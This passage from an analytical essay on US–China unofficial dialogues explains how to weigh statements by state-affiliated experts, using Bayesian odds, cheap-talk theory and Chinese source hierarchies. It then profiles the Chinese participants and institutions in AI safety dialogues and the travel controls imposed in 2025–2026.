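Individual experts suffered some of the consequences when relations between their governments worsened. Besides the harassment at airports, Yao says, Chinese participants found it harder from about 2017 to get American visas, and those who got in faced new security restrictions. They began to worry about their personal safety and became less keen to attend. Li Bin also complained about treatment at the border and added that the United States had imposed sanctions on some of the organisations that usually took part. He asked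 for political assurances that the dialogues were legal.

Yao and Li give no numbers or names, so outsiders cannot tell how common these incidents were. Their American partners seem to have taken the incidents seriously. Santoro and Gromoll thought customs and immigration problems were more likely than political protest to explain the Rocket Force's absence from the last meeting in Hawaii. If they are right, American border officials contributed to the decline in Chinese participation that the Pentagon's agency later cited as a reason for ending the series.

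Americans ran risks as well. The organisers who set up the laboratory exchange in the 1990s recognised that a real or perceived mishap could end a scientist's career and that a security mistake could lead to an accusation of espionage. The Stanford authors wrote that the Cox Report had cast suspicion on Asian-born employees of American companies, even those who had taken part in no exchange. By 2020 participants from both countries spoke of professional and sometimes personal risks in joining even an unofficial dialogue. Chinese experts could also get into trouble with their own government for what they said abroad. This had been the main danger for Soviet scientists, whom the KGB could harm far more than an American visa officer could.

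### Were the gains zero-sum?

Most of the information exchanged did not help one side at the other's expense. The Americans wanted Chinese planners to understand US policy, and the Chinese wanted Americans to know which weapons threatened China's ability to retaliate. But raising a concern could reveal something useful to the other side. The Americans once said they were worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, which would make them hard to tell apart in a war. The Chinese replied that this worry made them more confident in the arrangement. China had learned that the practice might deter an attack, although both countries would suffer if it led to a nuclear war by mistake.

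China gained new experts at no loss to the United States, which could have trained more of its own. A shared vocabulary helps both sides, even when they use it to argue. Velikhov's campaign against missile defence was more a dispute over policy than a contest between two countries, since many American scientists agreed with him and some had taught him the arguments.

Delay in starting official talks came closer to being zero-sum. If those talks would have slowed the Chinese build-up or made it more visible, each year without them favoured Beijing. But China gave something up too. Its delegates spent fifteen years asking the United States to state that it accepted being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, and only the US government could have made that statement.

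The theft of a warhead design would have harmed the United States. Better locks and accounting for Chinese nuclear material benefited both countries, because terrorists who stole some could use it anywhere. Panofsky thought that making foreign weapons safer from theft and accident helped American security more than the alleged spying had harmed it. Visa refusals and ruined careers hurt both sides, since experts who stopped attending the talks could no longer explain either government to the other.

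## How to weigh what a state-affiliated expert says

How much either side learned from these talks depended on how well its delegates judged what they heard. It is more useful to ask how likely a speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false than to ask only whether he was honest. If he would have said it anyway, his listeners have learned almost nothing about whether it is true. Honesty alone is not a sufficient test, because at least one honest physician passed on the false account of Sverdlovsk, and a delegate under instruction may be telling the truth.

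### Bayes' rule and the parity assurance

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how far a statement should change a listener's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who thinks a claim 60% likely has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. On hearing a statement, the listener multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false:

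new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for the claim, and a ratio of one tenth is equally strong evidence against it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an American thinks it 60% likely that a rival state will not seek nuclear parity. A delegate approved by that state then assures him that it will not. The delegate would say this with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. The second figure is high because a state planning to catch up has good reason to hide it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.78 and the American's belief rises from 60% to only 64%.

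Nine more delegates may then give the same assurance. If all ten are following one instruction, the other nine add no evidence, because anyone who had heard the first could have predicted the rest. A listener who mistook them for ten independent witnesses would multiply by 1.19 ten times and end up about 89% sure. This mistake is easy to make with a large delegation, because hearing the same thing from a general, a diplomat and a physicist feels like confirmation.

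Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the second one. If the delegate of a state secretly seeking parity would give the assurance only half the time, belief would rise to 74%. So people who disagree about how much weight such an assurance deserves are disagreeing about how tightly the state controls its delegates and how much it wants to hide.

A listener can learn more from the absence of a routine statement than from the statement itself. In the example, a delegate has a 5% chance of not giving the assurance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If he avoids a question about parity, the listener's confidence in the claim should fall from 60% to about 27%.

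For the same reason, people who study state-controlled media look for small changes in stock phrases. Alice Miller, in *Valedictory*, her last article for a journal on Chinese leadership politics, gives the example of the "four modernisations", a slogan that Premier Zhou Enlai introduced in 1964. For years the Chinese media listed agriculture first and industry second. In February 1981 they swapped the two and kept to the new order. Officials never explained the change, and analysts could notice it only if they knew the old order, but its consistency showed that it was deliberate.

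### Admissions against the official line

A delegate who contradicts his government's public position can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a listener thinks it 30% likely that leaders in the other capital are arguing about a policy they present as settled, and a delegate then admits that they are. If the probability that he would say this is 0.30 when there is a debate and 0.03 when there is none, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the listener's belief in the debate rises from 30% to about 81%. The admission is convincing because few delegates would report a debate that did not exist, even though most would keep quiet about a real one.

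But a state may stage such candour. It might want its delegates to seem frank so that foreigners will believe them on other subjects, or it might use a supposed debate to deliver a warning. If staging raised the probability of a false admission from 0.03 to 0.15, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and belief would rise only to 46%. What the American participants heard about the 2008 debate on no first use could have been a real disclosure, an authorised warning or both.

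One way to weigh a remark is to ask what the state would gain by scripting it. Santoro and Gromoll report that some Chinese participants in the early rounds of the US–China nuclear dialogue reluctantly conceded that American nuclear protection helped keep Japan and South Korea from building their own nuclear weapons. Beijing disliked those alliances, and the admission gave the Americans an argument for keeping them, so it is hard to see why anyone would have scripted it.

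### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker knows a fact and sends a message about it, and a listener then decides what to do. If both want the same outcome, the speaker can tell the truth. If their interests differ a little, the listener cannot trust a precise claim, because the speaker would shade it in his own favour, but may still trust a rough one. He might believe that a country has "hundreds" of missiles but not that it has exactly 350. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer a believable message has to be, and beyond a certain point the listener should ignore it.

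In the nuclear dialogue, the Americans discounted China's pledge of no first use, and the Chinese were just as sceptical when Americans told them that missile defences in East Asia were only for use against North Korea. Santoro and Gromoll quote one of the Chinese army's participants as saying, "We are not idiots". They add that Chinese military leaders were said to judge capabilities rather than intentions, because intentions can change quickly.

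Threats can also be unreliable evidence of a government's plans. Chinese strategists said that if the United States attacked their nuclear forces, China would have to retaliate "with all it had". A government that wanted to deter an attack would say this whatever its plans were. Roberts concluded that China had been building a force increasingly capable of limited use. That force was better evidence of China's options than the warning was. The strategists may still have been sincere, since a country can own flexible weapons and still expect a nuclear war to get out of control.

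The theory of cheap talk assumes that speakers face no penalty for what they say, so it is less useful for judging someone who might be punished. The economist Gao Shanwen took a serious risk when he questioned China's growth figures, so his remark deserved more attention. Whether a delegate takes a similar risk depends on what would happen to him at home, and a foreigner often does not know that.

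### Five practical tests

#### Disagreement inside a delegation

If delegates contradict one another on a point of substance, they are probably not all repeating an agreed position, so a listener can treat them as partly independent sources. But a government may allow argument on a question it has already settled, or on one where it does not mind what foreigners hear. The people arguing may also have no influence on the decision.

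Agreement among experts is an equally imperfect sign that they have been told what to say. The Chinese experts who apparently all favoured official nuclear talks were not following instructions, since their government rejected the idea.

#### Change over repeated meetings

Repeated meetings make an expert's statements easier to interpret because visitors can compare them with earlier ones. Santoro and Gromoll found that after seeing much the same people twice a year for almost a decade, the Americans could more easily tell when the Chinese side was unusually confident, angry or confused. They said the dialogue gave early warning of issues of special concern to China. A lack of change could also be informative. Roberts says that in the later rounds the Chinese were still making the arguments about arms control that they had first made in the 1990s, which suggests that the Americans were hearing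 a fixed position.

The questions delegates ask can also show what worries them. In the mid-2010s the United States was preparing to deploy THAAD, a missile defence system with a powerful radar, in South Korea. China turned down an official technical briefing, but its delegates received one in the unofficial dialogue. They asked how quickly operators could redirect the system and how many batteries South Korea would need. Santoro and Gromoll thought the questions were so specific that the Chinese must have studied the system in depth beforehand. Such questions are better evidence of real concern than another speech against THAAD, though a delegate can also ask them because someone told him to collect the answers.

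This test is limited because a change can have several causes. Chinese participants resisted the American idea of strategic stability during the Obama years and later warmed to it. Years of discussion may have persuaded them. But the change came just as the Trump administration was abandoning the idea, and Santoro and Gromoll raise the possibility that this was why. Once Washington had dropped the idea, Chinese experts could use it to criticise American policy without conceding anything.

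#### What the speaker publishes at home

Foreigners can compare what an expert tells them with what he writes in Chinese or Russian. If he reassures them about his country's arsenal but tells readers at home that it must grow, the foreigners should discount the reassurance. If he says the same thing to both audiences, he is at least not tailoring it to foreigners.

Miller's account of Chinese political communication shows why a match between a delegate's remarks and a published article may mean less than it seems to. She distinguishes public media from "internal" publications, which circulate only through authorised channels. The authorities control what appears in public media, but for internal publications they mainly control who can read them. Specialists can therefore disagree more openly in internal publications, which help leaders reach decisions, while public media explain those decisions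 afterwards. A match with an article in the party newspaper may mean only that the delegate and the newspaper are both following the party line. A match with an internal article would be more revealing, but foreigners see relatively few of those.

Even confidential writing calls for caution, because the people who write it want to please their superiors. Aleksandr Topchiev's reports on Pugwash, for example, had to satisfy the people who would approve his next trip. Public writing has become more varied. Miller notes that Chinese specialists have openly disputed one another's views on foreign policy in the media since the mid-1990s, so an expert's published opinion may be his own and tell a foreigner little about what the leaders think.

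#### Closeness to decision-makers

An expert who briefs the leadership is more likely to know its intentions than one who relies on press reports. The retired general Yao Yunzhu remembered one session as especially impressive because Hu Side, whom she calls China's top nuclear scientist, briefed the Americans on the modernisation of China's arsenal. He knew more about the subject than a professor of international relations would have. But he also had more secrets to keep, which is the main drawback of relying on senior people. Pyotr Burgasov was in a similar position when he spoke about Sverdlovsk, since he had the most reason of any speaker to know the truth and the most to protect.

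It is hard for outsiders to judge how close someone is to the leadership. Miller came to assume that contacts who said they knew what was happening in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing, did not know, and that those who declined to talk about it probably did. She admits that this is anecdotal, but supports it with her eighteen years in government in Washington, where she found that officials exchanged all sorts of rumours about their leaders but very few had any idea what went on in the Oval Office. She also thinks that analysts overvalue personal contacts because a first-hand account seems realistic and uncensored. Her rule is of limited use to a visitor, because the contacts it identifies as probably well informed are the ones who decline to talk.

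#### Physical access

Measurements that foreigners make themselves usually provide the strongest evidence, because a state cannot easily control the results. Soviet officials could tell physicians what to say about anthrax, but they could not change the wind readings already held in a foreign archive. Seismometers in Kazakhstan recorded ground motion regardless of what anyone in Moscow had said about nuclear tests.

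The host still decides which buildings visitors may enter and when, so a visit may settle little, as at the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar. Inspectors also cannot measure intentions. Satellite images can show that a country has built a hundred missile silos, but not why its leaders wanted them or how many missiles they plan to put in them. For that, foreigners have to rely on what people say.

These tests work best together, provided they do not share the same weakness. A domestic article and a conference remark may both follow the same official instruction, so their agreement adds little evidence. A seismic record that agrees with the remark is stronger support because the speaker's government did not control it.

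### How China analysts rank sources

Analysts of Chinese policy also weigh statements by the authority of whoever issued them. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, 2013), a study published by the US National Defense University, sets out three parallel hierarchies, shown here with the most authoritative sources at the top.

| Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily*, the party newspaper |
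|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Statement by the Chinese government | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice-premier | Statement by the Foreign Ministry | "Commentator" article |
| Minister or head of a party department | Statement by the ministry's spokesman | "Observer" article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a ministry press briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

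Godwin and Miller stress that an analyst should look at who is speaking before how alarming the words are. A warning that an opponent is "playing with fire" is far more significant in a *People's Daily* editorial than in a minor newspaper article. The ranking of sources also changes over time. "Observer" articles had disappeared in the 1960s, but one appeared in August 1999 during a dispute over Taiwan.

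China's border conflict with Vietnam shows how the system can work. In July 1978 only regional border officials protested. A vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August, and the Foreign Ministry began issuing strong protests in its own name in October. On 10 November *People's Daily* asked Vietnam in an editorial, "How far will you go?" In another editorial, on 25 December, it told Vietnam not to complain later that China had given no clear warning. Chinese troops attacked on 17 February 1979. Godwin and Miller infer that Beijing had decided to use force by the time of the December editorial.

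That sequence is clearer in hindsight than it would have been at the time, because similar warnings have also come before crises that ended without a war. Godwin and Miller count four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004 in which Beijing used these signals, and it did not attack the island in any of them. In September 1999 the warnings were sharper and came from higher up than in any other dispute since the Cold War, but they stopped within weeks. Beijing was not necessarily bluffing, because it was threatening to act only if Taiwan went further. But even the most authoritative statement is better evidence of the government's position than of what it will do next.

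Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, divides sources more broadly in a 2012 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. His authoritative sources include senior Foreign Ministry officials. His quasi-authoritative sources include *People's Daily* articles published under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like the Chinese for "voice of the Central". The newspaper's international staff appear to write these articles. He classes most signed articles and low-level commentary as non-authoritative.

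By these standards a professor or retired general at an unofficial meeting ranks very low. This often lets him speak more freely, because foreign governments will not treat his words as a commitment. But he may be expressing a personal opinion or trying to get his own leaders' attention. Miller points out that Chinese experts advance their careers by pitching ideas to the leadership, much as their counterparts in Washington do. Some Chinese publishers also print fierce books and articles about foreign policy because such work sells. She gives *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the publishers of *People's Daily*, as an example of a publication with sensational content of doubtful value to analysts.

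Foreigners who overlook a speaker's rank can badly misjudge policy. Around 2010 many foreigners worried that China was calling more and more issues "core interests", on which it would not compromise. Swaine, in *China's Assertive Behavior*, traced the phrase through official and unofficial sources. Unofficial commentators had applied it to the Yellow Sea, islands disputed with Japan, trade and the value of China's currency. The government had repeatedly and officially applied it to only three specific issues: its claims to sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Swaine found the South China Sea harder to classify, because American newspapers had reported that Chinese officials called it a core interest in a private meeting.

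Swaine's research also shows what an analyst can miss by reading only senior officials. The earliest use he found of "core interests" for China's own foreign policy was in an article by a Chinese scholar in early 2002. The foreign minister first used the phrase that way with the Americans in January 2003, when he told the US secretary of state that Taiwan was one of China's core interests. An analyst who followed scholars would have seen the phrase about a year earlier, but could not have known that the government would adopt it and ignore many others.

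### What a spokesperson is good for

An official spokesperson can still be worth hearing, because people often need to know exactly what a government's position is. Ten identical assurances about parity are weak evidence of whether a state will build more weapons, but good evidence of its official line. For example, a listener might think there is a 50% chance that a state has an agreed position on some question. Suppose the whole delegation would have a 95% chance of using the same wording if there were an agreed position, and a 5% chance if there were not. If he then hears them all use the same wording, he should be 95% sure that there is one.

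Miller makes a similar point about Chinese public media. Their reports may be untrue, but an analyst knows where they came from and can ask why the leadership wanted people to hear them. Analysts developed this approach during the Second World War to study Nazi propaganda. The political scientist Alexander George later compared their conclusions with captured German records and the diary of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. Few people who interpret delegates' remarks can check their work this way.

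A precise official position also gives the listener something to question. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue regularly said that Beijing would begin official talks "when the conditions are ripe" but, according to Santoro and Gromoll, never explained what the conditions were. The Americans could conclude that Beijing wanted to avoid an outright refusal and either had not settled on its conditions or did not want to reveal them.

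Spokespeople also carry messages home, as the Chinese experts did when they explained American policy to their leaders. A loyal delegate may be better at this than a dissenter, because his superiors have less reason to suspect him of taking the foreigners' side. But he may have misunderstood the message. American delegates explained many times that refusing to make a no-first-use pledge was different from planning to strike first. Most of the Chinese delegation came to accept the distinction, but some still took the refusal as a sign of such a plan, so Beijing may have received conflicting accounts of the same conversation.

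Lewis Dunn, the former American arms control official, has suggested using unofficial talks to explore an issue and then passing the results to government negotiators. In his essay for Roberts's collection, he argues that official talks would put an "official stamp" on assurances that experts had already given. A government faces worse consequences for breaking a formal assurance than for having an expert who turns out to be wrong, so the formal assurance is usually better evidence. It is still far from proof, since the Soviet foreign minister falsely told James Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

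## Who the Chinese participants in AI safety dialogues are

Many of the Chinese participants in the four main AI forums come from universities, state laboratories and foreign policy institutes. Tsinghua University in Beijing has sent people to all four. Very few participants come from the companies that build China's most capable models.

### The main forums

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior scientists together to discuss extreme risks from AI. Four people started them in October 2023: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing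 and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Each produced a joint statement, and Yao signed all five.

The organiser is the Safe AI Forum, which began inside the research group FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024 (FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). It worked with state-backed laboratories on both meetings in China. Its partner in March 2024 was the Beijing Academy of AI (FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In July 2025 its partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting. Tsinghua's announcement of that meeting lists the hosts but not the funders.

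The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have discussed AI and national security since about 2019. Hass and Edelman (2026), two former US officials who take part in the talks, say in their podcast *From Geneva* that mutual interest rather than trust has kept the talks going. Edelman's Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Edelman values the format because participants can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Hass adds that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and others make sudden progress.

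In July and October 2023 the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, as the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. The Chinese side came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese experts* (2024). ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, DailyAI reported, so the North American companies met mainly academics. Governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, although the press called them secret.

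The fourth forum covers the digital economy more broadly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held its eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Sixteen Chinese and eight American delegates discussed semiconductors, AI and wireless networks. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names them all, which is unusual for an off-the-record meeting. The Chinese delegates include trade association officials, law professors and a semiconductor executive. Neither list includes anyone from a leading AI developer, and the delegates recommended bringing AI companies into future talks.

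Xiao Qian was on that list too. An American who heard the same view from her there and at the Brookings talks would have only one source for it, and her colleagues at the same Tsinghua institutes would not be fully independent sources.

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI were foreign policy and military people, with few scientists or industry representatives. Sun Chenghao knew this first-hand because he works at Xiao's centre. The scientists' dialogues partly address this complaint, but people from industry are still scarce.

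### Officials, scientists and laboratories

Fu Ying is the most prominent former official. She was a vice-minister of foreign affairs and now leads the Tsinghua centre where Xiao and Sun work. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiles her alongside Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.

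Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Several of China's leading AI start-ups have hired from the undergraduate class he founded.

Xue Lan, a public policy expert, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. In 2021, under his chairmanship, the committee published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. He signed two of the first three statements from the scientists' dialogues.

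Some participants fit several descriptions. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the same national committee and the director of an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. He also briefed the UN Security Council in 2023. A foreigner might know him as a scientist, an adviser or the head of a local government's institute, depending on the meeting.

The main state-backed laboratories are the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names their heads, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, among the Chinese scientists who speak most about safety. Two research institutes belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development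 (CCID), has little history in AI and does some work for the defence industry. CCID also coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, whose executive secretary was in the digital economy delegation. A delegate who represents industry can therefore have close ties to a ministry institute.

Chinese and foreign researchers also meet at technical conferences. The participant list for an April 2025 conference in Singapore (SCAI, 2025) includes the head of safety research at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the head of safety systems at OpenAI.

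Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, is the main non-state participant. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led after the British government's 2023 AI summit. In July 2024 Concordia ran a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai where Bengio appeared with the directors of two Chinese laboratories (Concordia AI). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* calls Concordia the most active Track 2 connector between the two countries' safety specialists.

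### How the five controls apply to them

Nearly all these people are affiliated with the state, but that doesn't show whether anyone tells them what to say. There is no public evidence that any of the five participants discussed here has received written instructions for a dialogue. This is only weak evidence that they received none, because historians learned the contents of the Soviet directives decades later, from archives.

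**Andrew Yao** helped to found the scientists' dialogues, so it is unlikely that a ministry chose him to take part, although one could have stopped him. He went to London in 2026, and as a serving dean he presumably needed his university's approval. The best evidence that he speaks for himself is that he has said much the same thing in China. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Many foreigners were listening, so the remark doesn't clearly show whether he tells his own side the same thing he tells outsiders. It is also unclear how much he risked, since the Communist Party leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision that same month and he had just received Xi's letter. It is not known whether he reports on the meetings afterwards.

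**Xue Lan.** Xue's work includes advising the government, so reporting back is the easiest form of control to infer in his case. Asia Society finds that the Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including his institute. Officials probably learn what he hears from foreigners without giving him any secret assignment. Outsiders don't know whether officials also give him questions to ask or subjects to avoid.

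**Fu Ying** is a career diplomat who knows how to present a government's position. In 2025 she announced a new organisation that she said had government support. She almost certainly had official consent for that announcement, but this does not show that officials approve her other remarks. In a newspaper article about the launch, she disagreed with Bengio and argued that open-source AI has safety advantages because outsiders can find its faults. That position suits China's developers, many of whom release their models openly. It is also a reasonable technical argument that many Western researchers accept, so we cannot tell from it whether she was following instructions.

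**Zhou Bowen's** laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. If the rules that American think-tank analysts described in 2018 still applied, central authorities would have vetted the topics and the foreign guests. That would restrict the meeting more than Zhou himself. The rules on his travel are not public. In July 2025, his laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing risks from advanced AI, so a foreign scientist can compare what he says with a technical document.

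**Kwan Yee Ng.** Ng has no state employer to select her or file reports on her. But her employer, Concordia, relies on state laboratories as partners and on a government-backed conference as a venue, and it could lose both if it displeased officials. Its staff therefore have a reason to be tactful, though no public case shows officials using the threat. Concordia does take care to separate itself from the state when it describes Chinese opinion. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter, told foreign readers that the experts it quoted did not speak for the government but helped shape debate in China. One source was the security ministry's institute, which it called one of China's most respected think tanks without mentioning the ministry.

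### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, to test advanced models and study their dangers. The following year the Biden administration prepared to link such institutes in an international network. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who has studied Chinese AI policy for years, writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that China did not want to be left out. He says foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered.

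Some Chinese scientists wanted an AI safety institute for their own reasons. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for an institute in July, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began competing to become China's institute, and some set up websites that presented them as such. Parts of the bureaucracy also competed to control it. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that gave the institute a name close to its final one, but months passed without an announcement.

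The government avoided choosing one institution over the others. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Xue's institute, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories, CAICT and CCID. Xue's institute and Qi Zhi hosted the launch at an official side event. It came too late for the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted it as a bid to join international discussions.

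Singer and colleagues conclude that the Association mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. It had no visible budget or dedicated staff, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 employees. The Association does not test models, though several members do. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that the government may not have decided what it wanted.

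The name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to stress safety to foreigners and growth at home.

The Association has since taken on a little domestic work. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the Association reissued a slightly expanded version under its own name. DeepSeek was missing from that second round, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out, so the Association evidently could not or did not compel the country's best-known developer to take part.

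The Association's place in the state is unclear. Fu wrote only that it had government support. Singer and colleagues guessed in 2025 that this support might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission. A year later Sheehan wrote that "I and others were told" that the Association sits under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. The two accounts may share some sources, since Singer and colleagues thank Sheehan for commenting on their draft. His report is plausible because the NDRC had been gaining influence over AI policy, but it is secondhand and describes an informal arrangement.

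If this is true, people speaking for the Association have a link to one of the most powerful economic agencies in China. But the NDRC is mainly concerned with growth, and it might value the Association more for access to foreign meetings than for its warnings. Singer and colleagues see the leadership as a whole in a similar way. They think the experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, while the government probably backs them mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. An independent expert can therefore hold a post that the state created for diplomatic reasons. A foreigner at an Association event has to ask whether a speaker is presenting his own research or the network's agreed position.

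### Access without power

Sheehan wrote his guide after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. He found that the Chinese best placed to deal with Americans "often don't hold real power within the system", and that those with power often lack the experience or inclination to talk to foreigners.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is Sheehan's clearest example of the second group. It writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, and companies must register and test their models under its system before release. It also serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. For years its tests mostly covered politically sensitive content, but bodies under it have since produced a detailed list of AI risks that includes loss of human control. An American who wanted to compare testing methods would learn a lot from its staff.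 In the early 2010s it often dealt with American technology companies that hoped to enter China, but he believes it has little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials.

The Foreign Ministry, by contrast, meets foreigners constantly, but Asia Society says it lacks the technical skill, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI policy. It therefore relies on Xue and Fu, so a visitor to Tsinghua may meet people who can explain the diplomats' thinking but have no say over how the regulator tests a model.

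Sheehan warns that parts of his map are informed speculation, because outsiders struggle to follow the rivalries between ministries. The NDRC's role in coordinating AI policy, for example, is neither formal nor public. Some of the people who talk to foreigners also have more influence than their posts suggest. As an adviser, Xue cannot issue orders, but he has a recognised channel to the State Council and his ideas can influence policy.

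The United States has a similar problem, which Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap" and finds in both governments. The American centre that knows most about testing advanced models cannot regulate them, and the security agencies with more authority are not set up to evaluate them. According to Asia Society, American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists, even at international meetings that both attended. The Americans who hear Chinese scholars explain their government at an unofficial meeting may therefore have no more influence over their own government than the scholars have over theirs.

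### The official delegation of May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists the Chinese bodies that sent people. Comparing these bodies with the institutions in unofficial talks shows which parts of the state a foreign expert can reach indirectly.

| Body at the official talks | Role in AI policy | Closest link to the unofficial talks |
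|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy on AI | Consults Tsinghua experts, including Xue Lan's institute |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research strategy and funding | Published the 2021 norms from Xue's expert committee |
| NDRC | Economic planning and coordination | The Association, by Sheehan's account |
| Cyberspace Administration | Binding rules and testing | None among the Association's known members |
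| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and standards | CAICT and CCID |
| Party office for foreign affairs | Party direction of foreign policy | None identified |

The biggest gap in the unofficial forums is the Cyberspace Administration, which decides whether a Chinese model may be released but has no obvious representative there. The official list omitted both the state laboratories that evaluate models and the companies that build them.

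Accounts of the meeting disagree about who brought technical expertise. Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026 that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Asia Society thinks both sides relied on diplomats and generalists. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, although its arms control department now coordinates the ministry's work on AI. Watson's list does not show which account is right, because a ministry of science can send an engineer or a diplomat. Hass blamed poor preparation more than the choice of participants. He called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

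### Travel controls in 2025 and 2026

Beijing reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving the country* attributes this advice to fears of data leaks, technology theft and foreign recruiters. By May 2026 the advice had become a rule requiring leading staff at private companies to get approval before leaving the country.

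Dozens of outlets reported the approval rule, but the story came from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, and Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. The rule is still credible because it extends controls that China already applied to state company executives and researchers in sensitive fields.

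Bloomberg reported in late September that some of the restrictions now cover families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the story, says that the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives need approval even for short trips. Officials had told founders of well-known start-ups about the wider limits. The measures are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted employee's family. A researcher whose family needs permission to travel has more to lose by offending officials, even if the state only aims to stop him from emigrating.

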